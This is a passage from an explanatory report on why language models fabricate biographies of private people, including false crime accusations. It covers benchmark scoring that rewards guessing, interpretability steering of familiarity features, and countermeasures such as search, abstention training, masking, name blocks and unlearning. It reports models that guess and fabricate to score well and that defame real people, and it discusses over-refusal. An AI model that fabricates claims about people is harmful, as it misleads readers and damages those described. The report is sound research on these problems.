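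The later theorem doesn't need that assumption, so it holds even if some people come up far more often than others. But it requires each correct answer to be random and independent of all the others, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for most of a biography. A person's name is a clue to their nationality, their nationality is a clue to where they live, and their job narrows down the likely employers. Where such clues exist, a model can guess well enough to bring its error rate below the bound.

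Another objection is that the bound explains too few of the errors models make. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong when those facts appear several times in its training data. They expected this to be true of academic papers, since even uncited ones usually appear on their authors' web pages and in several indexes. Yet the models in Zhong and colleagues' test failed almost completely on papers with few citations. Either those papers were rarer in the training data than Kalai and Vempala supposed, or the models could not retrieve what they had learned. GPT-4o's success at picking the right authors from a list suggests the second explanation.

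The theory also sharply separates facts that appear in the data from facts that don't, whereas the studies of fame mostly find that errors increase gradually as fame decreases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may have too little capacity to store everything it has processed, which would affect rare facts most. So a model may get a fact about a little-known person wrong either because the data lacks it or because the model fails to produce it.

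### Why scoring rewards guessing

Fine-tuned models still guess often, even though they could escape the bound by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this to the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never score worse than an abstention. A model that guesses a random birthday for each of 365 strangers will, on average, get one right and 364 wrong, which is one point more than a model that always answers "I don't know" would score. Developers who compete on such tests therefore have a reason to prefer the model that guesses.

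The paper looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer that is partly fabricated. The paper argues that adding a few specialised tests for fabrication would not help much as long as the main rankings reward guessing.

Giordano and Razniewski's ranking of 20 models has a similar effect, even though they designed it to evaluate factual knowledge. They rank models by a score that combines precision with the share of reference facts covered. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, at 83%, but came 18th because it covered so few facts. Gemini 3 Flash came third with a precision of only 39%. GPT-5 Nano would be much safer for private people, although the score may be a sensible way to rank models for use as encyclopedias.

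The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold in each question and base the penalty for errors on it. For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. If a model's confidence in its answer is 80%, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − (0.05 × 9) = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

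The arithmetic is sound, but the paper doesn't show how much of the fabrication in today's chatbots comes from scoring. It surveys benchmarks but reports no experiment in which changing the scoring made a model fabricate less. If GPT-5.4's empty answers about people come from safety training, they suggest that a developer can teach a model to abstain on a sensitive subject without changing the usual benchmarks.

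Searching the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. If a search finds nothing about Varnholt, a model that developers have rewarded for guessing may still do so.

A single penalty would also treat all errors alike, regardless of their severity. The paper acknowledges this limitation, and says that matching penalties to real-world harm would be impractical because the harm varies so much between uses. For accusations of crime, a rough rule would still be better than none. At a threshold of 99%, a model would lose 99 points for a false accusation, so it would have to be almost certain before naming anyone as a criminal.

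## What happens inside a model when it meets an unfamiliar name

Scoring may explain why many models guess, but not why one model declines to describe Ilse Varnholt while another writes that she was sentenced to prison. Some researchers have looked for the reason in the calculations models perform when processing a name.

### How researchers find features and test them

A model processes a question in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers use a second program, called a sparse autoencoder, to break each list down into a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. Some features appear mainly when the text is about one thing, such as basketball.

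A feature may appear with unfamiliar names without affecting the answer. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the feature while the model is running and see whether the answer changes. Adding more of a feature is called steering. Careful researchers also steer with random patterns of the same size as a comparison, because any large disturbance can change an answer.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used these methods on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that appeared with one group but hardly ever with the other, and found some that followed this pattern for all four kinds of subject. One appeared with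 the misspelt name "Michael Joordan" and with Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist.

Without steering, the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown subjects. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly all of them. Strengthening a known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

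The researchers had found these features in the base model, which has not been trained on when to decline. Fine-tuning therefore seems to use a familiarity signal that pre-training has already produced. The unknown-name feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which the model normally uses to retrieve facts about the person.

### A default that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. When they removed the chat formatting and had it complete a sentence about him, it answered "Pickleball".

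In a chat, features that lead Claude to decline to answer appear to be active by default. When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name activates other features that suppress the default ones, so Claude answers "Basketball". The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate those other features, so Claude declines. The researchers tested this by artificially activating the familiar-name features in the question about Batkin, and Claude then named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

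This mechanism can misfire. When the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

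According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, misfires can happen when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That would put people at risk if their names appear only in a race result or on a staff page. However, the misfire the researchers traced involved Karpathy, whose field of work Claude got right. The same thing plausibly happens with barely documented people, but his case doesn't show it.

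If the mechanism works as Anthropic describes, a private person with an unusual name, such as "Ilse Varnholt", may be safer than one who shares a name with a celebrity. A bookkeeper called Michael Jordan has a name that would switch off the model's default refusal to answer. The experiments did not test namesakes, so this is only an inference.

Anthropic's researchers also found results that their account does not explain. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. To get interesting effects, the researchers generally had to change features far more than the original questions did, and they concluded they had identified only part of the mechanism.

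### What later experiments found

Later studies confirm that models internally distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but disagree about how far this controls the answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used the prompt closest to what users ask. The study gave open models from four families the Polish for "Who is …? Answer in one sentence", with the names of real and invented Polish athletes, writers and musicians, and also tested questions about cities.

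A simple classifier that read each model's internal numbers before the answer began could distinguish real subjects from invented ones fairly well in all four families. Yet three of the four models that Brzezinka tested for refusals never declined in 1,600 answers each, a quarter of which were about invented subjects. These models wrote answers even though their internal numbers held a usable signal that a name was unfamiliar. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split, with some models often declining to describe little-recognised people and others always producing a confident biography.

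Gemma-4-12B was the exception in Brzezinka's test. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. Unfamiliarity was therefore probably not the only cause of its refusals, and it may also have learned to be cautious about people. The two causes could be hard to tell apart inside a model, because *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a core and diverge sharply only in the final layers.

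Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, are more sceptical about the role of familiarity. In the smallest Gemma 2 chat model, their classifier separated real subjects from invented ones, such as the country of Norlandia, without error. But multiplying the strength of a feature that marked unfamiliar names by up to 50 did not make the model decline more often. Steering with the average difference between the two groups made it fabricate more. Ferrando and colleagues used a different feature, which may explain part of the disagreement.

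In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) retested the original feature. They reproduced its strong effect on refusals, but setting it to a value near the top of the range it reaches in ordinary questions made almost no difference.

| Study | Model | Change | Questions about | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and Li | Gemma 2 2B | Usual steering with the unknown-name feature | Unknown subjects | Rose from 33% to 79% |
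| Che and Li | Gemma 2 2B | Same feature, near the top of its normal range | Unknown subjects | Rose 1.5 points, possibly by chance |
| Che and Li | Gemma 2 2B | Same feature, far above its normal range | Unknown subjects | Rose 12 points |
| Brzezinka | Gemma-4-12B | Steering away from familiarity | Well-known athletes | Rose from 24% to 100% |
| Brzezinka | Gemma-4-12B | Steering towards familiarity | Obscure and invented athletes | Fell from 73% to 0% |

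The first row differs from the next two partly because the usual steering also changes the tokens after the name. When Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B towards familiarity, the model fluently invented biographies of people it had previously declined to describe. Brzezinka acknowledges that this doesn't prove that the model's own familiarity signal normally determines whether it answers.

Che and Li also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown subjects into matching questions about known ones. This reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in refusals. In another test, they asked about the same subjects by their common names and by rare aliases, and the model was right 11 percentage points more often with the common names. Copying all the internal numbers at the name from one question to the other recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying the known-name feature alone recovered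 none of it. Familiarity probably matters, but the model seems to represent it across many features rather than one.

### Familiarity is not truth

If developers could tell from a model's internal numbers that it was making something up, they could catch a false biography before anyone reads it. Several earlier studies suggested that true and false answers look different inside a model. Cheang and colleagues argue that the difference mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something it associates with the name, and what it recalls may be false.

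Researchers tested detectors separately on errors that come from a false association with a name and errors that have little connection with it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3-8B, the detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on errors of association and between 0.86 and 0.93 on the other kind. Training the model to decline to answer had much the same limitation.

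Part of this result follows from how they sorted the errors. They counted an error as an association only if it depended on the name more strongly than correct answers do on average, so some resemblance to correct answers was inevitable. But the resemblance also appeared when they disturbed parts of the model that they had not used for sorting, which makes their conclusion more convincing. Ferrando and colleagues' findings are compatible with that conclusion, since their best feature for telling right answers from wrong ones in another small Gemma model scored only 0.73.

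A detector of this kind should therefore work quite well on a wholly invented story about Ilse Varnholt. It would be much less reliable for Hood, because text about him links his name to bribery, and a false claim that he was convicted could look like ordinary recall. The same probably applies to people whose namesakes have criminal records.

Cheang and colleagues did not test whole biographies, in which a detector would have to judge each claim separately. Outsiders can't run such a detector on a commercial chatbot, because they can't access its internal numbers.

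### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can also make fabrication worse. If human trainers write sample answers containing facts that were not in a model's pre-training data, the model may learn to answer whether or not it has the information. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea on PaLM 2, an older Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts, then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

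The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. Accuracy fell most when the researchers used only unknown facts and continued until the model had learned them all. It then correctly answered 56% of the questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning. Stopping early kept this figure at 96%, because the model had not yet learned most of the new facts.

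*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with invented people, which makes it more relevant to biographies. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. The researchers taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the details of some of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions. When all the fine-tuning examples of one kind, such as questions about universities, concerned people new to the model, its accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half, even for people it had already learned about.

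After this training, the model attended less to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a few known facts at the end of training restored much of the attention and reduced the errors. The evidence linking attention to errors is mostly correlational, but the link is plausible, because a model that makes little use of the name "Ilse Varnholt" can only produce the sort of biography that usually follows such a question.

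Both studies are relevant to noyb's request that OpenAI fine-tune its model to describe Holmen accurately. His real biography would probably be largely new to the model, and training on new facts caused errors in the experiments. One man's details would hardly matter among millions of examples, but thousands of similar corrections might cause errors unless OpenAI mixed them with enough familiar facts.

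### Why do invented lives contain crimes?

We can't be certain that false biographies contain crimes unusually often, because published cases overrepresent shocking errors. Still, Holmen asked a neutral question and got a false story about a child murder, which needs some explanation.

The best-supported explanation applies to people whose names appear near crimes that they reported or wrote about, as Hood's and Bernklau's did. Cheang and colleagues showed that models make errors of association, and Hu and colleagues found that a strong association can override a detail that should settle the question. One question in the second study is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to get there too. Four models got between 4% and 36% of 500 such everyday questions wrong. The association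 between Hood and "bribery" may likewise override the word "reported" in an article about him, but neither study tested accusations of crime. The explanation also doesn't account for Holmen, because nobody had linked his name to a crime.

For people like him, a more likely explanation is that the news often mentions otherwise unknown people because of a crime or an accident. A model that has learned this pattern might continue an unfamiliar name with a police report. This explanation is conjecture, but the feature that Ferrando and colleagues used to tell right answers from wrong ones is suggestive. Of the four passages they list that activate it strongly, three are news reports about a fire, a shooting and a patient whose condition the police had described. The fourth is about a card game. All four mention something undisclosed or undecided, so the feature probably tracks missing information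 rather than crime.

The question can also lead a model to make an accusation. Volokh asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by professors, so any professor it named would be accused of harassment. Jung and Gonen tested questions that imply that a subject exists, but not ones that imply wrongdoing. Even Holmen's neutral question implied that there was something to say about him, and a notorious crime would give a model something to say if it had no career or achievement to report. This is also conjecture, but it fits his case better than the other explanations do.

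These ideas would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask several models neutral questions about thousands of invented names and count how many answers mention a crime. They could also fine-tune copies of a small model on invented news stories that name some people as witnesses and others as prize-winners, then compare how often the models' answers link each group to a crime.

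## Which countermeasures reduce false biographies

Developers can protect people from false biographies without knowing why models invent crimes. They can give a model web pages to work from, train it to abstain from answering, remove names from its training data, filter its output or warn readers. Almost all tests of these measures used famous people or subjects other than people. Some measures protect private people much less than famous ones, and web search may even leave private people worse off.

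### Web search

Web search has the strongest published results. In OpenAI's tests, it lowered GPT-5-Thinking's error rate on biographies of notable people by almost three quarters. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also lists results for questions such as "Who is Xochitl Gomez?" (an American actress), where web search cut the error rate from 1.4% to 0.8%. The choice of model mattered at least as much. According to OpenAI, GPT-5-Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as its older model o3, whether or not the models could search the web.

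*Profiling for Pennies* studied people closer to ordinary than an actress, who has plenty of accurate web pages about her. Its subjects were 30 consenting researchers, chosen at random from the first authors at a computer science conference. Each model received a name and an employer. Without search, Qwen3 Coder almost always refused to answer. With search, it always answered and gave about six facts per person, but its score for facts was only 8.2%, or 9.6% with extra reasoning. The score may be low partly because the model missed true facts, but its answers were still poor. These researchers had professional web pages for the model to find, and Ilse Varnholt may not have any.

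A search engine matches names, and obscure subjects share names more often than famous ones do. Braslavski and colleagues noticed this with rivers. Among the roughly 41,000 rivers with an English Wikipedia page, 3,293 names belonged to more than one river, and eight rivers are called the Colorado River. *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes several retrieval systems that had to find the birthplace of a man named Walker. One answered that he was born in either Balwyn or Colac, two places in Australia. Another replied that the documents described several people called Paul Walker, each with a different birthplace. The paper lists the second system among those that confused different individuals, but a landlord who asked about Ilse Varnholt could hardly get a better answer, because he would learn that he had to find out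 which woman the pages described.

Adding more pages doesn't always help. When Braslavski and colleagues gave their fact-checking program extra Wikipedia pages, it found support for slightly more of the two small models' claims about obscure rivers (29% instead of 25% for Llama, and 31% instead of 27% for Qwen) but for fewer of their claims about famous rivers. In Chinese, the extra pages lowered the score of GPT-5's answers about rivers from 38% to 20%, probably because the program ranked irrelevant passages too highly. A chatbot that writes from search results depends on similar rankings and probably runs a similar risk, although this experiment did not test that. Such a chatbot can also make claims that its cited pages don't contain, as Keene and Wolf River Electric allege about AI Overviews.

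*ADAM* (2025) proposes using a curated database of biographies instead of the open web. Its software looks for an exact match in the database and gives the model that entry before the model writes anything. The method is meant for lesser-known people and people who share a name, and it may well suit minor historical figures. It can't help Varnholt unless somebody adds her, and a database of private people's lives would threaten them more than the occasional false biography does.

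A search feature would be safer if it declined to answer when the retrieved pages don't clearly describe the person in the question. OpenAI particularly needs this rule when it relies on search for corrections, because a search for a private person who has complained may find only other people with the same name.

### Training models to abstain

A model should abstain when it has no reliable information about someone, and developers can train it to do so. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, review several attempts, including R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer the questions it is confident about and refuse the others. They also point out that a model can abstain too often. In one of Bang and colleagues' tests, the largest Llama 3.1 model fabricated least often when it answered, but it refused 57% of the questions it should have been able to answer.

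That refusal rate would be far too high for a general assistant. It would do much less harm if it applied only to questions about private people, because a user who gets no answer can ask the person directly, while a person may lose a home over a fabricated conviction. A developer could therefore set a higher confidence threshold for describing people with no public role, but it is difficult to decide who those people are. If the test were whether someone has a Wikipedia page, which is roughly how OpenAI identifies public figures, most town councillors would count as private, though voters have good reason to ask about them.

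Better models may not solve the problem on their own. Jung and Gonen tested 21 models on parts of their collection of invented subjects. Larger models, reasoning models and models specialised in medicine or law often fabricated more than smaller general-purpose ones. They also concluded that how models behave on invented subjects is a fair guide to how they behave on real but rare ones, which makes the result more relevant to people with little public record.

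Careful prompting might help a little. Chatbots fabricate less when asked whether a subject exists, so a prompt could have them answer that question first. For people, the prompt would have to ask whether the chatbot has any information about the person, because somebody called Ilse Varnholt may well exist even if the chatbot has no information about her. This version remains untested.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a developer choose a limit on how often a system outputs a biography containing any false claim. Llama 3.3 70B first writes 20 biographies of the same person. GPT-4o then rates its confidence in each claim between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies these ratings to score each biography.

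Suppose one biography of Varnholt claims that she is a bookkeeper and has two daughters. GPT-4o rates the first claim at 0.9 and the second at 0.8, so the biography's score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Another biography adds the claim that she was sentenced to prison, which GPT-4o rates at 0.1, so its score is 0.072. The system discards every biography that scores below a threshold and chooses among the rest. It can always choose to abstain, which counts as correct.

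To set the threshold, the researchers use a calibration set, a group of people whose biographies they have already checked. For each of these people they estimate the chance that the system would output a biography with an error. They then choose the lowest threshold that satisfies this condition for *n* people:

(sum of the *n* error rates + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ permitted error rate

With 632 people checked and a permitted error rate of 10%, the individual error rates may add up to at most 62.3. That is 10% of 633, which includes the next, unchecked person, minus a safety margin of 1 for that person. Emmenegger and colleagues tested this method on 682 subjects from FActScore, holding back 50 at a time, and the error rate stayed within the permitted rate at every level they set.

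The guarantee is an average over people who resemble those in the calibration set, all of whom have Wikipedia articles, so it doesn't cover Varnholt. Even among people it covers, a 10% limit would allow a system to describe 80 famous people perfectly and give false biographies to 10 out of 20 obscure ones. Extending the guarantee to private people would require a calibration set of private people, who would have to check their own biographies, as Staufer and Morehouse's volunteers checked GPT-4o's guesses.

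The new system's pattern of abstentions is still encouraging. It mostly left well-documented people's biographies intact and abstained on people about whom the model had little information, whereas an older method, by Mohri and Hashimoto, deletes doubtful claims from everybody's biography. A private person is better off with an abstention than with a shortened biography that might still contain a false accusation. However, the biographies the new system did output were slightly more likely than the older method's to contain at least one error.

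### How users react to refusals

Emmenegger and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the results for helpfulness, completeness and fluency, and it rated heavily edited biographies above abstentions. Nahar and colleagues found a similar result in people. In February 2026 they recruited 599 US adults, who each rated 18 answers to general-knowledge questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. In one group, half of the answers were true and half were deliberately false. The other four groups also got either two or four refusals, with or without a reason.

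Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The table shows their average satisfaction with refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among 18 answers | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The reasons were short, such as "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information". They clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the smaller difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. Refusing also did not increase participants' trust in the systems, since they rated the remaining answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

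A company that trains its models on user ratings therefore has a reason to let them guess, and benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining add another. Users may accept refusals more readily, though, when they ask about private people. The participants asked questions with well-known answers, so a refusal was a real failure, whereas few users would expect a chatbot to have information about a stranger who works at a village school. Most people also ask about strangers only now and then, and participants minded refusals least when they were rare and came with a reason. However, no one in the experiment had anything at stake, and people who do, such as a landlord in a hurry, may be less patient with refusals.

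### Refusal rules and masked names

Some refusals come from a privacy rule rather than a lack of information. OpenAI reported high success rates for these refusals, but the rates apply to details such as home addresses, which it trains its models to withhold even when those details are online. The company told the Canadian regulators that it had no figures on whether its models would disclose opinions or rumours about people, and a false accusation is more like a rumour than an address.

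OpenAI also promised that by November 2026 it would test a rule requiring its models to withhold the names and birth dates of public figures' young children. The rule would not cover Holmen's sons, because their father is not a public figure. A rule against writing any biography of a private person would have protected the whole family, and the Apertus tests suggest that models can learn such a rule, though not equally well in every language.

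Masking hides personal details in the training data before a model processes the text. OpenAI's tool masks private people's names and social media handles, as well as personal telephone numbers, email addresses and home addresses. It uses context to classify names as those of private people, public figures or fictional characters. It masks a politician's home address but leaves their office address in the data. OpenAI says it used the tool throughout the training of the models that now run ChatGPT.

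OpenAI reports that in its own tests, the tool found 98% to 99% of the personal details in a public benchmark and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of other text. The tool's labels also largely matched those of human annotators on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts. OpenAI had first fine-tuned the tool on a small part of the benchmark, which probably improved its score there. If the training data mentioned private people a billion times, even a tool that missed 1% to 2% would let through 10 to 20 million mentions.

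Tools that detect names may miss people with unusual names more often than others. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) collected about 12,000 human names that a model could mistake for something else, such as a medical syndrome, and put them into sentences where either reading makes sense. A tool could do well on ordinary names and still miss many of these.

It is also unclear whether a model with less data about Varnholt would abstain more or guess more. *Position* (2026), a paper about deleting training data, treats fabrication as an expected result of removing information. Tests with invented subjects suggest that the outcome depends on the model. Masking therefore needs to be combined with training the model to abstain. It might make that training more effective, because a name masked everywhere would be entirely unfamiliar to the model and so should not cause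 the misfires that Anthropic described.

Masking could also make confusion between namesakes worse. Suppose the tool hides every mention of Ilse Varnholt the bookkeeper but keeps Ilse Varnholt the cyclist, a public figure. Everything the model learns about the name then concerns the cyclist and her doping ban, so a landlord who asks about the bookkeeper is more likely to read about doping. Researchers could test this quite easily by training two copies of a small model on invented namesakes and masking one of each pair in only one copy's training data.

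### Name blocks

OpenAI's last resort after a complaint is a name block, which filters both users' questions and ChatGPT's answers.

Many people first learned about these filters in late November 2024, when users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It broke off mid-answer and showed an error message. Users soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block within days.

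The episode showed that OpenAI could suppress a name throughout ChatGPT without telling anyone, and that users could not distinguish a privacy measure from a fault. A block can also attract attention. Users speculated about which David Mayer wanted to disappear and what he had to hide, and such speculation could further harm a person falsely accused of a crime.

A filter that blocks the string "David Mayer" affects everyone with that name. While the block lasts, a teacher called David Mayer may be unable to get help with his CV, and his colleague may get only part of a summary of a meeting that Mayer attended. Anybody who knows that a name is blocked could also hide it in a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising the page.

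Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it, so blocks work best for private people with rare names. A block on "Maria Müller" would affect thousands of women, while one on "Ilse Varnholt" would inconvenience one cyclist and almost nobody else.

Name filters are also easy to get round. They leave the model's weights unchanged, so a user who misspells the name, or asks about the bookkeeper at a particular school, may still get the story about prison. Each company keeps its own list, so Varnholt would have to make separate requests to OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The Canadian regulators relied on OpenAI's description of its filters, and there is little evidence of how reliably the filters work.

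### Removing a falsehood from the weights

A better countermeasure would be to change the model so that it no longer produces the falsehood. Researchers call removing something a model has learned "machine unlearning". *Position* defines it strictly, as producing a model that behaves like one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be removed.

If a forum post falsely called Varnholt a thief, *F* is that post. A model that has successfully unlearned it may still repeat the accusation if copies of the post remain elsewhere in *D*. As far as anyone knows, no document ever accused Holmen of murder, so in his case *F* is empty. The target of unlearning, a model trained on *D* without *F*, is then the model OpenAI already has, and that model meets the definition even if it still calls Holmen a murderer.

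OpenAI could instead treat the true details about his family as *F*. That might stop the model from getting his home town and his number of sons right, which would make a false story less convincing, but it wouldn't stop the model from inventing one. *Position* states that unlearning does not guarantee factual answers, and that making a model abstain is a separate policy decision.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a paper on models that invent software package names, reports a similar difficulty from work by Tan and colleagues. Aggressive unlearning damages a model's other abilities, while cautious unlearning lets the model replace the removed claim with a new fabrication. If OpenAI used unlearning to remove the false claim that Holmen was convicted of murder, the model might say he was convicted of fraud instead. Tan and colleagues therefore train the model to say something like "I'm not sure"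 in place of the claim they remove. For a wholly invented story, this training is the part of the procedure that would help.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) describes a method for finding and removing information that a model has memorised incorrectly. The software compares several of the model's answers with trusted evidence, marks the passages that lack support, traces them to a small part of the network and edits that part while trying to preserve the model's other abilities. The tests included TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The paper acknowledges that where the model lacks knowledge, correction may be needed instead of removal.

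This approach seems more promising for Hood than for Holmen. News reports can serve as trusted evidence about Hood, and the model presumably learned to associate his name with bribery. For Holmen, there is no reference work to check an invented crime against, and a model that is guessing may invent a different story each time, with no single false association to trace. An edit that makes the model abstain whenever somebody asks about him would suit his case better. It would work much like a name block inside the weights, and it might also catch misspellings.

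### Disclaimers and source links

All these measures try to stop a false biography from reaching the reader, while disclaimers and links are meant to help readers who have already received one. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment could only partly tell true answers from false ones. Their ratings imply an average accuracy score of about 3.9 out of 5 for the true answers and about 3.1 for the false ones, so even the false answers scored above the middle of the scale. Participants who particularly disliked uncertainty were worse at telling the two apart.

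Some kinds of warning helped readers in earlier experiments that Nahar and colleagues review. Readers were better at telling true answers from fabricated ones when they saw a warning or relevant web search results. Highlighting passages that might be fabricated made readers more cautious, and phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced their confidence in an answer and their reliance on it. In another study, an AI-generated persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it lacked the information to answer, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases.

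Highlights and expressions of doubt apply to a particular answer or passage. ChatGPT's permanent notice that it can make mistakes appears under every answer, true or false, so it doesn't help readers decide which claims to doubt. We therefore can't assume that it has the same effects as the more specific warnings.

None of these experiments tested whether readers disregard an accusation against a real person, and a partial effect may not be enough to protect anyone. A landlord with ten applicants can reject Varnholt without believing that she went to prison, if he is slightly less sure of her than of the other nine. Unlike a juror or an editor, he doesn't have to decide whether the accusation is true.

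Links let readers check a claim, and the same review reports that cues about sources help them do so. Links work best for people with a public record. If there are no pages about Varnholt, a false claim about her will either have no link or link to a page that is about the cyclist or doesn't mention the claim. When there is a link, readers have to open the page and notice the problem.

The Canadian regulators' proposal to highlight every fact without a source would suit her much better, and the experiment with highlighted passages is the closest evidence that it would work. It would still fail when a model confuses two people with the same name, as in the claim about doping, because that claim does have a source.

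### Who has to do the work

Some of these measures protect people who never learn that a false biography of them exists, while others work only if someone complains or a reader is careful.

| Countermeasure | Best evidence | Main failure | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | GPT-5-Thinking's error rate on notable people's biographies fell from 3.7% to 1.0% | Finds namesakes or nothing, and can turn refusals into answers | Readers, who have to check the pages |
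| Training to abstain | Emmenegger and colleagues kept errors within a set limit for people on Wikipedia | Also refuses questions the model could answer, which users dislike | Developers, and users who get no answer |
| Refusing private details | OpenAI's own figures of 98% and 100% for older models | Covers addresses better than accusations | Developers |
| Masking names in training data | OpenAI's own test, in which its tool found 98% to 99% of personal details | Does not stop guessing, and may leave only a namesake in the data | Developers |
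| Name block | OpenAI's description of its filters | Silences namesakes and misses other descriptions of the person | The person described, who has to find the error and prove it, and any namesakes |
| Unlearning | Benchmark tests, including one on invented authors | An invented claim may leave nothing to delete | The person described, who has to report the error, and developers |
| Disclaimers | Experiments on other topics, reviewed by Nahar and colleagues | A general notice does not identify the false claim | Readers |
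| Source links | Experiments in the same review, in which source cues helped readers check answers | A private person may have no page to link to | Readers |
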